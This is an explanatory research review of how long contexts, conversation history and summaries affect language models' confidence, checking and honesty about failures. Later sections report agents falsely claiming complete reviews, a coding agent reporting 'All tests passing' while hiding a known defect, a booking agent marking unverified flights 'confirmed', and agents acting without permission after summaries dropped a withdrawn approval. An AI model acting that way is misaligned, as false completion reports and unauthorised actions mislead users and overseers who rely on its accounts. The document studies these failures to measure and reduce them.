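A model may have good reason to be more or less confident when its reasoning changes, so Rodionov and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and varied only the length of the prompt. They took the reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written for MATH-500 problems, deleted the last 64 tokens, and placed the rest after prompts with different amounts of padding. They then inserted a request to rate the partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows how often the model chose "Almost certain".

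| Context in which the model wrote the reasoning | Rated with no padding | Rated with 128 tokens of padding | Rated with 16,000 tokens of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Padding | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

All the figures in a row refer to the same pieces of reasoning, with only the text in front of them changed. In the bottom row, the share of top ratings more than doubled even though the steps, candidate answers and checks were identical. The model's higher confidence therefore can't have come from finding a better solution or making fewer visible mistakes.

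The columns show how much the reasoning affected the ratings. When rating without padding, the model gave its top rating to 62.0% of the solutions it had written in a clean context but only 41.2% of those it had written after padding. The lower figure is reasonable because the solutions written after padding were less thorough. When the model rated solutions after 16,000 tokens of padding, the gap shrank from 21 points to 5, partly because both figures were near the maximum. The ratings were therefore a weaker indicator of the quality of the reasoning when the context was long.

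The experiment kept the words of the reasoning the same, but Qwen3-32B had to process them again with the padding in its context, so its internal values could differ at every token. The cause must lie in that processing or in the step that turns it into a rating. It also seems to act early, since top ratings still rose from 16.8% to 36.8% when Rodionov and colleagues kept only the first half of the reasoning written after padding.

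The jump in top-category answers from 41.2% to 85.4% makes the change in confidence look larger than it is. Qwen3-32B nearly always chose one of the top two categories, 80–90% and 90–100%. If each category is counted at its midpoint, average confidence rose from about 89% to 94%. When the model gave a number from 0 to 99 instead, it typically chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 82.1% to 90.2%, which raises the average by less than a tenth of a point.

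When models express confidence as a number, they already choose the top of the scale, so their stated confidence has little room to rise. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it answered with a number and in 14% when it used words. A tester or user who sees only numbers could easily miss an effect of padding.

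### Whether the extra confidence was a mistake

Rodionov and colleagues compared confidence between contexts but did not measure calibration, so the higher ratings could have been the more accurate ones. MATH-500 is easy for recent models, and even Olmo 3 7B, which is much smaller than Qwen3-32B, scored 95% on it without padding. If Qwen3-32B did about as well, "Almost certain" was the right category for most of its answers, and the model was underconfident in the clean context.

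The published ratings do not separate right answers from wrong ones, so they do not show whether confidence rose on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 problems right. If padding moves only those 95 answers to the top confidence category, the ratings become more useful, but if it moves all 100, the 5 errors no longer stand out. Any rise in confidence would be harder to justify on the olympiad problems, where padding lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, but the study did not collect ratings for them.

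The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant text can change a model's confidence, which breaks the rule that padding should have no effect. It does not show that padding produces more silent errors. The evidence on confidence also comes from one model. The padding was easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas someone searching a lease file has hundreds of pages that might be relevant.

### Stopping sooner

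The same technique can test whether padding makes a model stop reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues again started Qwen3-32B from the same unfinished reasoning and let it write new tokens in place of the 64 deleted ones. The table gives the share of continuations that ended the reasoning or contained each word.

| Padding | Reasoning ended | "But" | "Maybe" | "Alternatively" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
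| None | 21% | 46% | 23% | 17% | 11% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 38% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 20% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

In one problem, the model had found by two methods that 196 has nine divisors. Without padding, it then checked once more, but with 16,000 tokens of padding it wrote its final answer at that point.

The share of finished reasoning is better evidence than the word counts, because the counted words don't always express doubt. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that in one Llama model, phrases such as "wait perhaps" were associated with higher confidence.

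The result did not hold for every model. In Qwen3.5-27B, padding raised the share of finished reasoning from 3.1% to 11.0% on the traces written after padding. In Gemma 4 31B, the share was 16.1% with and without padding, although earlier conversation turns made the model stop sooner. Padding had shortened Gemma's reasoning overall, so it must have done so in a way this test does not capture.

In another experiment, Rodionov and colleagues forced the models to continue olympiad solutions written after padding. They added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the solutions and either kept the padding or removed it.

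| Model | Accuracy with padding | After a forced check, padding kept | After a forced check, padding removed | Accuracy without padding from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Both models reasoned for longer and did better when the padding was removed, which suggests that padding also makes a check less effective after the model has started it. Removing the padding recovered most of Gemma's lost accuracy, but Qwen gained only 0.8 points, or about three problems out of 400, which could easily be chance.

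Fine-tuning restored most of the length of the model's reasoning, but the longer checks did little to improve its accuracy. The researchers trained an Olmo 3 7B model on problems with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Before training, 32,000 tokens of padding shortened its reasoning on MATH-500 by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. After training, the reductions were 2% and 2.3 points. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the reduction in reasoning length fell from 40% to 9%, but the loss of accuracy grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.3 points.

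### How models compute and use confidence

A model could work out its confidence when asked for it, or work it out while answering and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B. They found a confidence signal at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read any request for a rating. When they copied the internal values at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

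They also hid parts of the text from the model as it gave the rating. Hiding the question and answer had no more effect than hiding an unimportant token. Hiding the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, so the model was apparently using an assessment stored there. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal values at the line break explained 38%, so the stored assessment contained more than those probabilities.

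Padding could distort this signal when the model stores it or when the model retrieves it. A tester could find out which by copying the stored signal from an unpadded run into a padded one. If the rating fell to its unpadded level, the distortion would have occurred by the time the signal was stored. This test may be harder with reasoning models. In Magistral Small, the reasoning model Kumaran and colleagues examined, information about confidence was also spread across the reasoning, so copying a single position might not be enough.

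Internal confidence also affects whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 500 multiple-choice questions and could abstain. The researchers shifted its confidence by adding a pattern of internal values that they had found by comparing high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that right answers rose from about 20 to 50 per 100 questions, and wrong answers from about 14 to 43. If padding raises the same internal confidence, it could turn many abstentions into silent errors.

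Higher confidence also goes with less correction. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was right. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The wrong answers it endorsed had higher stated confidence than the wrong answers it rejected. It later changed 27% of the endorsed wrong answers and 97% of the rejected ones. A rise in confidence could therefore explain why a model stops checking after padding, but none of these three studies added padding, so the link is still a hypothesis.

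### Four explanations for the higher confidence

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model cuts its effort | Confidence does not change when the reasoning is fixed |
| Attention is diluted | Text similar to the reasoning has a larger effect than unrelated text of the same length |
| The model mistakes more text for more evidence | Confidence rises with added text, especially text that looks informative |
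| Unfamiliar inputs disturb self-assessment | Training on padded problems removes the effect, and short but unusual inputs also cause it |

**Less effort** can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings rose when the reasoning was held fixed, but it may explain some of the shortening. In *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), adding "1+1=?" as a second question cut two small models' reasoning about the original problem by 43% and 49%. Adding a statement instead cut it by 15% and 8.5%. Both additions were short, so length doesn't explain these cuts. The models apparently reason less about each question when they have more than one to answer, but that doesn't explain the effect of a Shakespeare play.

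It is also unclear whether less reasoning makes a model more confident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that confidence stayed high as tasks became harder when reasoning was short, but fell when reasoning was long. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash instead became more confident when it could reason for longer. However, the model was guessing how confident climate experts were in a statement, not rating its confidence in its own answer.

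**Diluted attention** follows from how language models weight the text they have read. The weight on a relevant token is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is that token's relevance score and the sum covers the scores of all the other tokens. An unrelated token has a low score and adds very little to the sum, while a token that resembles the relevant one adds a lot.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on small models that had to find a code number. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements about codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the damage came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. Shakespeare should therefore distract a model from a mathematics problem only a little, and less than lemmas would. The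 lemmas affected reasoning length only slightly more than Shakespeare did, which supports this explanation only weakly. However, finding one number is much simpler than checking a proof, and Liu leaves open whether length harms reasoning in other ways.

**Mistaking text for evidence** fits the finding that irrelevant retrieved passages can raise confidence. It also fits *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), where hints with no information raised one confidence measure by an average of 5.6 points in a guessing game, while real hints raised it by 14.1. But when Qwen3-32B mentioned the Shakespeare text in its reasoning, it dismissed the text as irrelevant. During one geometry problem, for example, it recalled the exile of Coriolanus, noted that this was unrelated and returned to the problem. The stored confidence signal might still respond to text that the model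 dismisses in writing. A tester could check this by rating the same reasoning after a play, random words, and plausible but useless hints, all of the same length.

Rodionov and colleagues favour **unfamiliar inputs** as the explanation, but accept that there may be others. The fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation for reasoning length, although the researchers do not report whether the training also lowered the confidence ratings. In one of Liu's experiments, leaving 32,000 tokens of filler visible did not reduce Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, but hiding them from the model's attention while keeping the gap in position numbers lowered it by 46 points. Such gaps never occur in training, so the result shows how much an unusual input can matter. Du and colleagues used the same technique, so their blocking experiment is weaker evidence than it seemed that distance alone is harmful.

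Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why confidence rises instead of falling. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible reason. It identifies a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right, and suggests that they may act as a default. If padding weakened the model's assessment of its answer but left this default intact, ratings would rise. But when Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma 3 27B's internal values for the answer with averages, so that the model could not assess it, confidence fell to the lowest category. That intervention is much cruder than padding, but it shows that a disrupted assessment doesn't always lead to high confidence.

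Unfamiliarity currently has the best support as a cause of shorter reasoning. None of the four explanations accounts for both the direction and the size of the change in confidence.

### Giving up because the answer is too long

Models can also stop early while expressing too much doubt. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (July 2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 12 need 4,095. The task had no padding, but the models had to write out every move, and they sometimes gave up with a warning that the answer would be too long to write. The researchers call this "context anxiety".

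The share of failures with such a warning varied widely:

| Model | Failures with a length warning |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The smaller percentages mean little because the automatic detector was unreliable. When its results for 50 replies were checked against human labels, it had falsely detected a warning in 21% of the replies without one and missed 20% of the real warnings. The human labelers also agreed with one another only moderately.

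Some of the warnings were correct. The paper says that every puzzle fitted within the models' output limits, but it also estimates that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move. At that rate, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 102,000 tokens. The Claude models had a limit of 64,000, so they were right to decline to write out the solution. The other models needed about 53,000 tokens for the same puzzle, which left DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 little room for reasoning within their limit of 60,000.

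Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the warnings to poor estimates of length. Models that gave a warning overestimated the length of their answers by 24% on average, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the models made these estimates after finishing, so a wrong estimate may not have caused them to give up. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 points lower in replies with a warning.

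The researchers then trained gpt-oss-20b on successful reasoning without warnings about puzzles with an even number of disks. On puzzles with 7 disks, the share of attempts with a warning fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two. Failures without a warning must have risen from at least 34% of attempts to at least 59%. This would hurt a user who relied on the warnings, although a warning in hidden reasoning may never reach the user.

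### One effect or two?

Both kinds of model stop before doing all the work they could, and they may do so for the same reason. A model might do less work whenever it treats space as scarce, either because a long input has used some of it or because a long answer will need it.

The details make it more likely that these are two separate effects. With padding, a model usually finds an answer, rates it more highly and skips some of the checks, and the examples from Qwen3-32B don't describe space as a problem. With a very long puzzle, a model may never produce an answer, and its output explains why. The effects also differ when the model succeeds. Padding shortened the reasoning, while correct Tower of Hanoi solutions with a length warning were 54% longer than those without one. In a grid path-finding task, correct solutions with a warning were shorter, so this difference may depend on the task.

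A model can also be confident that its candidate answer is right while doubting that it can write out a long solution. Padding could raise its confidence in the answer without affecting its confidence that it can write out the solution. In the lease example, a model might make a silent error by confirming too quickly that Unit 12 has a three-month notice period. The same model might flag a limit when asked to list every notice clause in the file, refusing because the list would be too long.

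An experiment could settle this by varying padding and required answer length separately, and by telling the model in half of the runs exactly how many tokens it has left. If both effects come from a belief that space is scarce, the token count should restore the checks and remove the false warnings. One result weakly suggests that it would not restore the checks. When Rodionov and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to reason with maximum effort, padding still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same as with the ordinary prompt. But they did not tell the model how much space it had.

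## When the context is the model's own conversation and work

In a long conversation or task, part of the context is the model's own earlier output, whereas a document such as a Shakespeare play stays the same whatever the model replies. The model therefore rereads an early mistake at every later step. Suppose an employee asks for the notice periods in all 40 leases, one after another. If the model gets Unit 5 wrong, the right answer for Unit 6 doesn't change, but the error may still affect what the model writes.

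### Answers that follow earlier mistakes

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested this with a task in which no answer depends on another. The model receives a DNA sequence and writes the partner of each letter (T for A, G for C and so on). The researchers kept the prompt the same, edited letters the model had already written, and had it produce the next letter again. Replacing right letters with wrong ones lowered the chance that the next letter was right by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 12.

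The models behaved as if their earlier answers were evidence, although the prompt contained everything they needed. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. A model copying a long sequence probably tracks its position by matching what it has written to the input, so wrong letters would make it lose its place. This is less likely with leases, because each one has a unit number.

Accuracy also fell with length. Amit and colleagues estimate that even when every earlier letter was right, the chance of getting the next one right fell from 92% at the start of the answer to about 23% at the longest lengths. They describe length as a bounded, secondary influence because most of the decline comes within the first 67 letters. But after accounting for earlier errors, the average decline was 43 points, about as large as the effect of the errors. The evidence about length is weaker because the researchers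 did not vary it experimentally.

### Confidence along a long answer

If later answers are less accurate, confidence in them should be lower. Amit and colleagues checked this with SALT, a set of tasks with long answers that a program can grade item by item. When they used the average probability of an item's tokens as its confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end, apparently because the probabilities did not fall as fast as accuracy. In a list of 40 notice periods, the last ten could look nearly as certain as the first ten but be wrong much more often.

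Recalibration reversed this trend. The researchers divided the scores into ranges and replaced each score with the share of correct answers in its range, taken from a separate set of graded answers. After this, ECE started high but dropped quickly and stayed much lower for most of the answer. One likely reason for the high start is that the replacement values came from all positions, so they would be too low for the early, more accurate items.

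Recalibration made the scores worse at ranking right items above wrong ones, partly because it gave every item in a range the same score. The original scores also ranked items poorly. When Amit and colleagues compared only items from the same response, as an employee checking one long list would need to, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7.

### More clues, or just more turns?

A user may add information at each turn of a conversation, so the model's confidence should often rise. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, published in January 2026, used guessing games to test whether it rises for the right reason. In one game, the model has to name a city and gets one clue per turn, for example that the city is in Asia, then that it is inland, then that it has a tropical climate. After each clue, the model guesses and the researchers measure its confidence in that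 guess.

Conversations differ in length, so the researchers label each turn by the share of the conversation completed. Turn 3 of 6 and turn 5 of 10 are both at an information level of 0.5. They group the turns into B levels and compute a version of ECE:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy at the level − average confidence at the level|

Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, while InfoECE groups them by how much the model has been told. Within an InfoECE group, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, so a signal could have a perfect InfoECE while giving its highest scores to wrong answers.

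The second measure, Kendall's τ, shows how steadily confidence rises. It compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

τ = (pairs in which the later turn has higher confidence − pairs in which it has lower confidence) / all pairs

If confidence over four turns is 40%, 50%, 45% and 70%, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means confidence rose at every turn. That isn't always desirable, because a clue that rules out the model's current guess should sometimes leave it less sure of the next one.

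The researchers compared five signals on four open-weight models from 2024. One is the probability that the model calls its guess true. A new one is the probability that it calls the clues sufficient to conclude that this guess is the answer. These are the results for the two larger models in the city game:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 70B: InfoECE | Llama 3.1 70B: τ | Qwen2.5 72B: InfoECE | Qwen2.5 72B: τ |
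|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| "Is this true?" | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| "Is the information sufficient?" | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Asking about sufficiency was clearly best here. The models named the right city on fewer than one turn in five, usually because several cities still fitted the clues, and the sufficiency question directs the model to that problem. It was less reliable elsewhere. In twenty questions, it lowered Llama's InfoECE from 0.68 to 0.13 but raised Qwen's from 0.42 to 0.46. False information can also be sufficient, which is the weakness that GRAB-RAG exposed.

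A model's confidence might rise with each clue only because the number of turns is increasing. To test this, the researchers replaced the latest clue with a placebo, a turn with no useful information. In the city game, a placebo might be the fact that people live in the city or that it has roads. The table shows average confidence before the turn, after a placebo and after a real clue.

| Model | True: before | True: placebo | True: clue | Sufficient: before | Sufficient: placebo | Sufficient: clue |
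|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 85% | 83% | 44% | 46% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 88% | 95% | 14% | 3% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 36% | 50% | 41% | 20% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52% | 67% | 81% | 65% | 53% | 52% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, learning that a city has roads raised confidence that the guess was true by slightly more than a real clue did. Confidence on the sufficiency question never rose much after a placebo, and the researchers take its frequent falls as a sign that it tracks evidence. That interpretation is generous, because a placebo removes no evidence and should leave confidence unchanged. Instead, confidence fell by 11 to 21 points in three of the four models, and for Qwen2.5 72B it fell just as much after a real clue. These falls are still errors, though they are usually safer than unwarranted rises in confidence.

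Agreement among samples was the steadiest signal in this game. It moved by only about 2 points on average after a placebo, counting rises and falls alike, and rose by about 10 after a real clue. A tester who mainly wants to know whether a model ignores turns that add no information might prefer this measure, despite its poor InfoECE.

The clues came from a fixed script without the model's earlier guesses. The placebo test therefore isolates the effect of extra turns, but it can't show what happens when a model reads its own answers.

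### When the user pushes back

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, kept the model's answers in the conversation. Three small open-weight models answered factual questions, and a simulated user then objected with messages such as "Are you certain about that?" or "That is a stupid response!" Most objections contained no evidence. One kind suggested a different answer, which was usually wrong.

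The researchers computed ECE separately at each turn. They call this ECE@T, where T is the number of the turn. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, before and after the first objection:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B: first answer | Llama 3.1 8B: after objection | Gemma 2 9B: first answer | Gemma 2 9B: after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
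| Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| "Is this true?" | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Trained probe | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its token probabilities did not fall enough to reflect this. In 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the objection, it had changed a right answer to a wrong one. A user who objects to a correct answer of "six months" could therefore get "three months" in reply, with a higher confidence score.

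The experiment's instructions limited every reply to a phrase of one to four words, with no explanations, so the models had no way to express doubt in words. An ordinary chat model could defend its first answer or say it was unsure which answer was right. The results therefore show that hidden confidence scores became less reliable under pressure, but not how often users would encounter a silent error.

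The trained probe stayed well calibrated. In one example, the model named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and the probe scored the answer at 65%. The model repeated the answer after two empty objections, and the score rose to 69% and then 75%. When the model switched to Henry of Grosmont, the score fell to 44%. The rise resembles the placebo effect, but it would be justified if right answers survive objections more often than wrong ones, because repeating an answer would then be evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so we don't know how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones.

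Results from later turns are harder to compare because the researchers ended a conversation once the model changed its answer. The fourth turn therefore includes only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then. Each turn also lengthens the conversation, and earlier turns can shorten a model's reasoning, as they did for Gemma 4 31B.

### Does the final report admit what was skipped?

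An agent may take hundreds of steps, but users often read only its final report, so they learn of a skipped step or a failed check only if the report mentions it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents admit that they did not read every file.

They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of billing software and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them. The files always fit in the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program then searched the agent's log to find which files the agent had opened. It used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if the log contained one distinctive line from it.

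Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The table shows how some of the models reported those incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
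| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Only the reports that admitted the gap count as flagged limits, and they make up 20% of the total. The other two kinds are both silent failures. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it mostly left the gap out, so it admitted the gap not much more often than the other models.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they had warned their users. A test that counted only missed defects would rank these honest agents below the ones that falsely claimed a full review.

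Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This is some evidence that a crowded context is not the main cause of these claims. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this.

Smyth and colleagues' rates are not typical of all agent work. They used only five tasks, and made them demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. But developers have observed the same problem. Smyth and colleagues cite system cards, which developers publish with their models to describe tests and risks. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

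Some agents hand part of their work to subagents, which are copies of the same model or other models that report back. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports failed to disclose it, depending on the model. The researchers combined the subagents' logs with the main agent's, so these figures may include main agents that did not know about the gap. If a subagent falsely reports that it read 20 files, the main agent may have nothing in its own context to contradict this. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

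### Doubts never expressed and doubts dropped

A report can lack a warning because the agent never expressed any doubt, or because it expressed a doubt while working and left it out of the report. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. An agent booking a trip skipped a requested check of the web page and wrote "Perfect!" Without ever verifying the booking, it then told the user that the booking was complete and added two flights to a real calendar as "confirmed".

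*DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, includes an example of the second kind. A coding agent found a defect in a file and did not fix it. It then ran the available tests, which passed, and wrote a final report with the status "CURRENT" and the line "All tests passing."

The labelling scheme for replies works on this report if the grader treats it as a reply with several parts:

| Part of the report | What the log shows | Label |
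|---|---|---|
| "All tests passing" | One smoke test (a quick basic check) and two regression tests passed | Correct |
| Status "CURRENT" | The agent had not changed the faulty file | Wrong and silent |
| No mention of the defect | The agent had identified the defect earlier | Silent failure, with a dropped doubt |

The first line is true, but it makes the false status more convincing. If the agent had written "The available tests pass, but I did not fix the defect I found", the unfinished work would have been a flagged limit. The code also failed a hidden test later, but *DecepEval* does not count that as a failure to disclose, because the agent could not have seen the result.

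If an agent expresses a doubt and later drops it, the doubt remains in the log, so a tester can look for earlier warnings and check whether each one was resolved or reached the report. This also applies to reasoning models that voice doubt in their reasoning and then give a definite answer. If the agent never expressed a doubt, the tester has to compare every claim with the record of what the agent did. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can faithfully report a mistaken judgement. An agent that misreads a failed check as passed and reports it as passed has made a silent error without hiding anything.

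Automatic graders handle clear cases well. *MCAIR* (2026) had GPT-4o mini label reports of failed tasks as honest if they disclosed the problem and unfaithful if they would make the user believe the task had succeeded. The model's labels matched human labels on 248 of 259 honest reports and 316 of 325 unfaithful ones. The disagreements tended to involve ambiguous or hedged reports, so human reviewers should check those first.

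### What a summary leaves out

Long tasks can outgrow the context window. Many agents then use compaction, in which the model summarizes its work and the software replaces most of the history with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

Compaction can turn a flagged limit into a silent error. Suppose an agent reads the lease for Unit 12 and notes, "The period is probably six months, but the amendment on page 14 is illegible." If the summary reads "Unit 12: six months", the same summary could have come from a fully legible file. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a model with only the summary cannot distinguish between the histories that could have produced it. An instruction to mention all doubts in the final report would not help, because the summary has already dropped this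 one.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that agents treated guesses in a summary as established facts. The researchers traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. This shows how errors spread, but not how common they are, because an agent also follows its summary when it succeeds.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on lost caveats. Small open-weight models worked on office and coding tasks in which some actions needed approval. In one run, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The agent's summary included the approval but not the withdrawal. Chu restarted the task from that summary four times, and the agent renamed the folder in two of those runs.

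Such summaries were rare. Two AI readers confirmed a false approval in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. These are minimum figures, since the readers saw only the summaries that a program had flagged. To measure the effect, Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and ran the tasks again:

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions, first two sets | Unauthorised actions, later set |
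|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 24 of 120 runs | 17 of 48 runs |
| Summary without the false approval | 7 of 120 runs | 11 of 48 runs |
| Full history | 0 of 120 runs | 4 of 48 runs |

Agents with the full history hardly ever acted without permission, so the information was available before the summary removed it. The benefit of deleting the false sentence is less certain. Chu pooled the first two sets only after seeing the results, and the smaller difference in the later set could be chance. In the first two sets, all of the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b.

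Summaries could also be too cautious. Some listed approvals that nobody required. In most of the cases Chu traced, the agent had earlier speculated "I might need approval" or something similar, and the summary presented this as a requirement. The speculation may not have caused the error, because the Qwen models no longer had their earlier reasoning in context when they wrote their summaries. But leaving out "might" can make a guess look like a restriction, just as it can make a doubtful answer look like a fact.

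A model may also omit problems from a summary on purpose. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries that two OpenAI models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data without disclosing it. According to OpenAI, better grading lowered the rate in later training.

Even an accurate summary can change a model's confidence. In the game of twenty questions, Llama 3.1 70B's average confidence that the clues were sufficient fell from 35% to 15% when it read them as a short summary instead of a conversation. Its accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. In the city game, its stated confidence rose from 81% to 88% without a matching gain in accuracy. Shortening the history did help small models reject unsupported questions about patients. But a confidence threshold set on full conversations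 may not work on summaries.

None of these studies measures how often summaries keep factual caveats. To measure this, a tester could plant one unresolved caveat, such as the illegible amendment, in each of 100 agent histories, then have the model write one final report from the full history, another from its own summary, and a third from that summary with the caveat restored. If the caveat appears in 80 reports written from the full history, 30 written from the summary and 78 written from the restored summary, the caveats are being lost in the summary. If it appears in only 30 reports under all three conditions, the model is dropping the caveats when it writes the report, and a better summary would not help.

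## Getting models to flag more of their failures

One remedy for silent errors is to restore caveats that a summary has dropped. Others range from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model, and nearly all of these also make the model withhold some correct answers.

### Telling the model not to guess

*Not All Needles Are Found* tested the simplest remedy, a stricter prompt, in January 2026. The researchers planted invented facts in shortened versions of Balzac's novels and gave four models 30-question quizzes. Some questions asked for a planted fact, some for an inference, and some for information that was not in the text. The ordinary prompt asked for the most logical answer. The stricter one also prohibited assumptions, added "Don't make it up" and told the model to write "Not mentioned in the text or story" if information was missing. The table shows scores on each model's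 longest text, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the stricter one.

| Model | Length in tokens | Planted facts | Inferences | Missing information not invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |

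Only GPT-5 mini changed much under the stricter prompt. If one question in ten were about missing information and the rest were split evenly between facts and inferences, then at GPT-5 mini's rates in the longest texts, the prompt would prevent about 2 invented answers per 100 questions and lose about 17 right ones. Averaged over all the lengths tested, the prompt lowered the model's score on answerable questions by only 4 to 6 points and raised its score on questions about missing information by a similar amount, so the losses were greatest in the longest texts.

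The required wording made the losses worse, because "Not mentioned in the text" is a silent error when it replaces a right answer.

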